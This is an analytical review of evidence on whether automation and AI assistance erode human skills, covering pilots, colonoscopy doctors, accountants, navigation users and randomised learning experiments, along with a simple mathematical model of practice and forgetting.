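
Complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

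Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it until it is too large to control, much as the autopilot on the China Airlines flight compensated for the failed engine. An operator may have no good way to check a computer that uses more information and makes decisions faster than she can. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether the computer's decisions looked broadly acceptable. If the company had installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the job, the operator might not be able to judge even that.

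Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They needed to know the current readings, which changes were under way, and what they would soon have to do. Even a skilled operator has no time for this when she has to take over suddenly from an automatic system.

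One way to tell a loss of awareness from a loss of skill would be to give the operator half an hour to study the plant before she takes over. If she then performs as well as she used to, her skill is intact. But long periods out of touch with the plant may wear down her skill too, because an operator who doesn't predict what the plant will do can't find out when her predictions would have been wrong.

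### Misjudging one's own ability

People decide whether to use an aid partly by judging how well they would do without it. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* applies this idea to memory, and Florean and colleagues report that people with less confidence in their own performance tend to offload more. Someone who underestimates her ability may use an aid she does not need and so get less practice. If this continues long enough, her ability may fall to the level she had assumed.

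People can also overestimate their own knowledge. Some researchers have found that they do this after using a search engine, perhaps because they confuse what they can look up with what they know. Florean and colleagues caution that findings about the harmful effects of offloading have not always held up when others repeated the experiments. An operator who overestimated herself would see little reason to practise, and might take over from the machine when she should not.

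*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) discusses a survey by Subramanya and colleagues in which knowledge workers who depended more on generative AI reported losing more skill. The survey measured only perceived loss, which is a poor substitute for a skill test if people overestimate or underestimate their ability.

### Deskilling and failed skill formation

Deskilling is the decline of a skill a person already had. *Brainrot* (2026) treats it as a gradual process that can go more or less far, rather than the complete loss of a skill. In failed skill formation, a person never acquires the skill, because a machine does the work that would have taught it.

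Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. A plant could cope with emergencies for 20 years after automation, then get into difficulty when the last of its former manual operators retired.

Losing a skill is also easier to remedy than never having learned it. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), Tatel describes early studies in which people who had lost a skill through disuse relearned it in far fewer attempts than they had first needed to learn it. A former manual operator might need only a refresher course, but an operator who had never controlled the plant by hand would have to start from the beginning.

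Whether people fail to learn a skill when working with a machine may depend on how they use it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to an AI assistant did not significantly reduce learners' later performance without it. The assistant gave complete answers only on request, and fewer than 40 per cent of learners given the assistant without added feedback ever asked for one. Learners who ask for the answer lose the chance to work it out themselves. Machine help may also make people more likely to give up when they work alone, as the title of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) indicates.

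### A simple model of practice

A small mathematical model can illustrate how practice and forgetting might combine. The numbers in it are chosen for easy calculation and not fitted to data. Let s be a person's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and let u be the share of the work she does unaided. Practice raises her skill at rate a·u·(1 − s), so she improves more slowly as she approaches perfection. Forgetting lowers it at rate d·s, so she loses more when she has more to lose. Together:

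rate of change of s = a·u·(1 − s) − d·s

A person's skill stops changing when the gain from practice equals the loss from forgetting, which happens at s = a·u/(a·u + d), where s is her skill, u is the share of the work she does unaided, a is the rate of learning, and d is the rate of forgetting. If a = 0.4 and d = 0.1, her skill settles at 0.80 if she does all her work unaided, 0.50 if she does a quarter of it unaided, and about 0.17 if she does a twentieth. Handing over the first half of the work lowers her skill only from 0.80 to 0.67, but handing over the other half as well would eventually reduce it to zero.

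In the model, deskilling and failed skill formation can also lead to the same level of skill, but at different speeds. The table compares an experienced worker with a newcomer when each does only a twentieth of the work unaided.

| Periods of work | Experienced worker's skill | Newcomer's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Eventually | 0.17 | 0.17 |

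After ten periods, the experienced worker is still about three times as skilled as the newcomer. A one-period study would measure a loss of only 0.07, but she will eventually lose 0.63.

### Which skills fade fastest?

The model has one rate of forgetting, but real skills fade at different rates. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles about people who had learned something and then not used it. Their performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations on average, enough to take a typical trained person down to about the 17th percentile of people who had just finished training.

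Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32, although the speed figure came from 637 people and the accuracy figure from 8,082. A worker who has not done a task for months may therefore still do it quickly but make more mistakes.

These losses did not grow steadily with time. They averaged 1.52 standard deviations after one to two weeks without use but only 0.65 after one to three months, probably because the studies used different tasks. About 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research closer to ordinary workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and time.

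*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) found a clearer trend in a larger body of research, 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. In the simple model, an unused skill halves in about seven periods, so a period would be roughly a month for the accuracy of a newly learned movement. It could be much longer for someone with 20 years' experience. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues cite identify practice beyond first mastery as the strongest protection against forgetting.

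Tatel's dissertation, which presents an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, found that people kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on artificial ones, and that occasional chances to perform a task slowed the loss. But Tatel thinks studies may underestimate forgetting, because people start to relearn a skill during the test. Someone giving CPR might recover her technique after a few poor chest compressions, but those first compressions could decide whether the patient survives.

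One job may therefore preserve some skills and erode others. In the model, if a pilot does a quarter of the work unaided, a skill with d = 0.05 settles at 0.67 and one with d = 0.2 settles at 0.33. The pilot might still fly smoothly by hand but struggle to work out what had failed. Margondai and colleagues report this pattern from aviation research.

### What else does the model leave out?

People can also learn by supervising a machine. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it. If an hour of supervision taught a quarter as much as an hour of unaided work, the skill of the person who does a twentieth of the work unaided would settle at 0.53 instead of 0.17. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what supervisors do. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply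 when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more during emergencies with the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot then freed the pilots to think about other things.

The model also leaves out new skills that may replace old ones. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should concentrate on specifying what AI systems should do and checking the results, but have found little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far. An accountant who becomes slower at preparing accounts may become better at finding errors in them. But Woods suspected that experts who check a machine's work need to know how to do that work themselves. If that is true of the accountant, her new skill will depend on her old one.

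Finally, a person may do less of the work unaided as her skill falls. Subramanya and colleagues propose a loop in which people delegate, become dependent, lose skill and delegate more. For example, a worker's unaided share of the work might always be a fifth of her current skill. If her skill starts at 0.80, she does 16 per cent of the work unaided at first. If that share stayed fixed, her skill would settle at 0.39 in the model. Because the share shrinks with her skill, her skill keeps declining towards zero.

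In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) study feedback between people and AI. Their model separates the ability to reason about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and AI can strengthen or weaken both. Human ability declines smoothly under some assumptions, but under others it has no stable level once reasoning contributes too little to knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis that is not yet established.

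## Do experienced people lose skills they already had?

Experienced people probably do lose some skills when machines take over the work, but most of the evidence is indirect. To observe deskilling directly, researchers would have to test people without the machine before and after a period of working with it. They would need the first test to know how skilled people were to begin with, and the tasks in both tests would have to be equally difficult, because otherwise a worse result may only mean that the second test was harder.

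### Pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by their instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising faults.

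Airline pilots who use automation still fly, however. They are supposed to monitor it, and some switch it off from time to time. To find out how much skill this preserves, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 5 of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot on, they missed four speeds and one altitude, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the busy task of breaking off a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown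 conditions.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons. A flight computer follows the whole route once the crew has programmed it, but a pilot using beacons has to keep checking the chart, work out the aircraft's position, and reset the equipment at each point along the way.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made an error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 |
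| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to operate the equipment, so their difficulty was keeping up with the flight. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

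The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When the altimeter on the pilot's side lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the control column shook to warn that the aircraft was close to a stall. Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

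These results fit the 1971 experiment, but Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots. Some of them may never have been good at diagnosing a false airspeed. The pilots also had more recent practice at hand-flying than at beacon navigation. Eleven of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised navigating by beacons. The two skills therefore differed in how much they were practised as well as in kind. Practice is unlikely to fully explain the difference in performance, because only two pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and the group still flew reasonably well that way.

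An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent of the time when they were navigating themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it. But some pilots may simply be more easily distracted and have always made more mistakes.

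Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so a pilot who had become less precise but stayed within 300 feet would have passed. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) used a finer measure, which was how far pilots strayed from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, and found that long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

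Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had also found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots who flew a 45-minute approach and landing. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) linked pilots' handling of the aircraft to how much they had recently flown by hand, but worried that conventional scores miss subtle differences between pilots.

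These pilots were not randomly assigned to short or long flights. Long-haul crews may be older or more tired, although comparing captains with captains and first officers with first officers removes some of that difference. Long-haul pilots also land less often because their flights are longer, so they would get less landing practice even without an autopilot. The studies are good evidence that pilots who fly less by hand do it less precisely, but they do not show how much of the loss automation caused.

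### The Polish colonoscopy study

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 that 77 per cent of US physicians and 70 per cent of nurses surveyed were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor looks.

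Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

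The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

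The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, so a change of staff cannot explain the fall. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for an average of 27.6 years.

Most of the fall came from two centres. The rate dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent at one and from 29.4 to 21.0 per cent at another. At the other two, it fell by less than one point and by about four points. The centres with the biggest falls had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without new equipment. The pattern among the doctors was similar. The five women started at 37.5 per cent and the 14 men at 25.2 per cent, and both groups ended at 22.4 per cent. The men's fall was not statistically significant by itself.

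### What else changed in Poland

The study included 795 colonoscopies from before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. But Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the apparent extra work may have replaced screening the doctors had previously done.

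The suspension may also have changed which patients came. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas than women, which should have raised the detection rate. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it could not remove a difference between 62-year-olds and 75-year-olds, for example. The records of more than a third of patients gave no reason for the examination.

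Zhou also points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Doctors who hurry miss more. If withdrawal times had fallen, haste would be the likely problem, but if they had stayed the same while detection fell, a loss of attention or skill would be more plausible.

On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 22.4 per cent on days when it was off and 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate on AI days should have been higher than 28.4 per cent. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate on both kinds of day. Or perhaps the doctors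 searched less carefully on both, and the AI made up for only part of it. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant after adjustment.

Budzyń and colleagues conclude that those earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using AI on some days makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will overstate how much AI helps. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI at all.

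Critics also noted that other measures did not clearly fall, which Margondai and colleagues find difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weakest for the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, which went from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is similar to the relative drop in the detection rate, but the number varies so much between patients that the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a fall of almost half. The doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it.

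### Skill, attention or habit?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards an explanation of this kind, suggesting that people who work with AI come to rely on it and become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking polyps, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Because both experiments studied doctors who had or expected such help, they would explain poor results on days without AI only if doctors kept looking at images the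 same way on those days.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal that published the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that a doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter, which could be a sensible use of her attention. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors got better at these tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. In their reply, three members of the original team described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

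The distinction between skill and habit matters because the remedies differ. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully might recover as soon as someone shows her the figures, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma would need retraining.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing the same people before and after. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

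| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better while they had the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often once they no longer had the AI, and three found them more often.

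Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using AI, whereas the doctors in the Polish study alternated between working with it and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish study, which is the main evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy, and the Pedersen study, which is the main evidence against it.

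The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which AI is best at finding and a doctor might most easily stop noticing. Each doctor's final score was an average over the whole third phase, which could hide a poor first few weeks. And with only six experienced doctors, the confidence interval was wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

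Okumura and colleagues found no decline over a longer period at a Japanese hospital (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). The hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved and the others stayed about the same. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement from experience or other causes could have hidden a loss from using it.

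In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in patients examined without AI and 16 in those examined with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 centimetres across, which makes them hard to overlook. The team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way that the matching had missed. This is a reasonable reply, but it also weakens the study's reassuring result, which depends on the same matching.

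Reviewers treat the question as unsettled. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the colonoscopy evidence inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a broader review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Accountants who lost their software

In a 2018 study, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila examined accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they no longer had the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American.

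This case comes close to what people fear from automation. The accountants relied on software for years, and their loss of skill did not show until they had to work without it and could not. The case also involves ordinary office work, where people have no scheduled simulator sessions to maintain their skills.

A single case can show that this happens but not how often. Companies that replaced their software without any trouble are less likely to attract a researcher. Nobody tested what the accountants could do before the software arrived, and the rules and procedures they once knew may have changed over ten years. An accountant who joined in the meantime might never have learned the tasks, which would be failed skill formation rather than deskilling. Forgetting a procedure is also different from losing judgement. Someone who has forgotten how to record the falling value of a delivery van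 could probably relearn it from a manual in an afternoon, whereas learning to notice that a figure looks wrong might take years.

### Drivers who use satellite navigation

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), cited by Margondai and colleagues, linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse and faster-declining spatial memory. They studied spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in finding one's way.

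The difference in memory at any one time could easily be a reason for using navigation devices rather than a result of it, since people who get lost easily have the most reason to buy one. The faster decline is better evidence, because a fixed difference between good and bad navigators would not explain it. But it still does not establish cause, because people whose memory is beginning to fail may start to use navigation more. To rule this out, researchers could ask a random half of regular users to drive without navigation for a year and then compare the two groups.

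Such an experiment would also have to distinguish skill from local knowledge. A woman who has followed spoken directions around Leeds for five years may never have learned its streets, but she might still have the skill to find her way across an unfamiliar town with a paper map.

### How well do the studies isolate skill?

A measured decline is good evidence of deskilling only if the study can exclude other causes. The table compares how well the main studies exclude them.

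| Evidence | Workload and difficulty | Effort | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Same simulated flights for everyone | Probably high, since pilots knew they were being tested | No earlier scores for the same pilots |
| *Flying the Needles* | Same type of landing task | Probably high | Fleets may differ in more than practice |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Many more diagnostic cases; partial adjustment for patients | Not separated from skill | Same 19 doctors throughout |
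| Pedersen and colleagues | Ordinary clinical work; fuller adjustment for patients | Not separated from skill | Same 13 doctors throughout |
| Rinta-Kahila's accountants | Real work after the software had gone | Not separated from skill | No earlier test |
| Dahmani and Bohbot's navigation users | Spatial memory rather than everyday driving | Not separated from skill | People chose how much to use navigation |

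The simulator studies control the task but test each pilot at only one point in time. The colonoscopy studies follow the same doctors over time, but the patients differ from one period to the next. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, then swap. An event such as the suspension of Polish screening would then affect both groups.

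A crossover trial alone would not show whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. Researchers could add a test using recorded colonoscopies that contain known adenomas, and pay the doctors for each one they find. A doctor who does as well as ever on the recordings but misses adenomas in the clinic can probably still recognise them. If she also misses them on the recordings, despite the payment, she has more likely lost some skill.

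## Does machine help stop people from learning and working unaided?

Machine help can leave people less able to do a task alone, but in some trials it made no difference or improved their later unaided work. Learners are easier to study than experienced pilots or doctors, because researchers can randomly choose which learners get help, then take it away and compare how well both groups do alone. If the helped group does worse, its members may have lost an ability they had, or they may only have practised less.

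### Fractions and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) describe three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Each session took about 15 minutes. Roughly half the participants practised with an AI assistant in a sidebar. In the two experiments on fractions, the assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

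The table shows how each group did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

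The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to leave out people who could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept the kind of weak participants who were removed from the comparison group, which would lower the AI group's score even if the AI did no harm.

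In the second experiment, everyone tried three easy fraction problems before practice, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. They lost similar shares of the two groups, about 12 and 13 per cent. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI group lost the AI, so the screen changed for everybody. With these corrections, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group still did worse, but the flaw in the first experiment may account for much of its gap.

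In the third experiment, participants read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text. They practised on only five questions, yet the gap between the groups in the final test was 13 points. The researchers counted answers given within five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Even so, the AI group attempted 92 per cent of the questions, so few of them had given up altogether.

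### Why did people give up sooner?

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that AI changes how long people expect a task to take. Someone who has just had a dozen answers in seconds may find two minutes of working out more tiresome than before. If so, she will be more inclined to use AI next time, which will make unaided work seem slower still. The other is that people find out what they can do by struggling with hard problems. Someone who never struggles may skip a problem she could have solved. The experiments did not test either explanation.

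A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so giving up more often can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers.

Lack of practice could explain both the mistakes and the skipped problems. In the second experiment, the comparison group worked through eleven problems and saw the correct solution after every mistake, while people who copied answers did little of this work. One of the three final problems had appeared among the practice problems. People with less practice would make more mistakes, and might skip more problems because the problems looked harder.

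On this explanation, the AI group failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. People who had used the AI mainly for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on the problems they had done before practice, which seems to contradict this. But the final test was harder, because two of its three problems had more than one step, while the earlier problems had only one each. The comparison group's score stayed about level, perhaps because practice made up for the greater difficulty.

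The participants also had little reason to persist, since they could skip problems without penalty. An accountant who cannot balance a client's books would probably try for longer.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to learning at work, where developers often have to learn a new library (ready-made code they can use in their own programs). The researchers recruited 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

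The developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The "17%" that Shen and Tamkin report is thus a difference in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. Their paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), which puts the average developer with AI at about the 23rd percentile of those without it.

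Developers with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of those with the assistant spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But the AI did help people finish, since everyone with it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, so they had more practice. Woods thought people would need this kind of expertise to catch a machine's mistakes.

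Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with AI agents, which write code without a series of questions. Their trial used GPT-4o, an outdated chat model, so it may underestimate how much learning a developer loses when an agent does the whole job.

In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people on the first recruitment site who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 per cent still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their participants not to use AI, so some may have secretly used it in the final test, which would tend to hide differences between the groups.

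### Does it matter how people use the help?

People who ask a machine for answers usually do worse afterwards than people who ask it for explanations. In the second fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent of them and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as the comparison group.

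The remaining 12 per cent said they had not used the assistant, and they did best, solving 89 per cent of the problems. They beat the comparison group by 12 percentage points, although both groups had worked alone. The most likely reason is that people who turn down help are more able or more determined than average. People who ask for answers may also be weaker or less interested from the start. The groups had not differed significantly on the three problems they did before practice, but three problems give only a rough measure of ability.

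Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of their AI group and found six patterns.

| How the developers used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
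| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven developers who asked only about concepts did almost as well on the quiz as those without AI, and finished slightly sooner. The two who scored 86 per cent had let the AI write their code, like the four in the first row, but then asked it questions about the code. Two people are too few to establish that this is a good way to learn. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a developer who already understands most of the code can ask better questions about it.

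Deducting points for help is one way to change how much of it people use, rather than letting them choose freely. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, with 124 people solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues to the correct order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and some participants lost 0.1 of a point per request while others lost 0.18.

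All three groups got faster. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 among people with no AI, 1.66 among those with expensive help and 1.32 among those with cheap help. The difference between the cheap-help and no-AI groups was only weakly significant (one-sided p < 0.10). Afterwards the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had had no AI took 92. Cheap help may therefore have slowed learning without stopping it.

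Wu and colleagues also found that the number of times people asked for help during the 20 minutes did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working before they asked did. Their model links one extra minute of independent work to 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers later. This link was only just distinguishable from zero, and the researchers had not randomised how long people worked before asking. Someone who enjoys puzzles would probably both wait longer and improve more.

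In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI help and then without it. On average, the help gave them no reliable advantage once it was removed. Those who had explained their thinking on at least 40 per cent of their turns did better unaided than people who had never had AI help, by 0.59 standard deviations. But they had chosen to explain their thinking, so the explaining may not have caused the difference.

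The same experiment suggests that people's work with AI may be a poor guide to what they can do alone. Among 97 participants, those who scored higher with help tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). After the unaided rounds, participants who had AI earlier also rated their own success higher than the comparison group did. A teacher who saw only assisted work might pick the wrong students for extra lessons, and the students might not notice the mistake.

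### Trials in which help did no harm

The clearest benefit comes from an experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). It gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use ordinary chatbots. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the comparison group got 56.3 per cent of the questions right, and the group allowed chatbots scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the comparison group scored 50.0 per cent and the other group was still 3.9 points ahead, though chance could more easily explain this smaller gap (p = 0.068).

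Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules during the first test. Without the rule-breakers, the effect falls from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the method used to identify them. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later.

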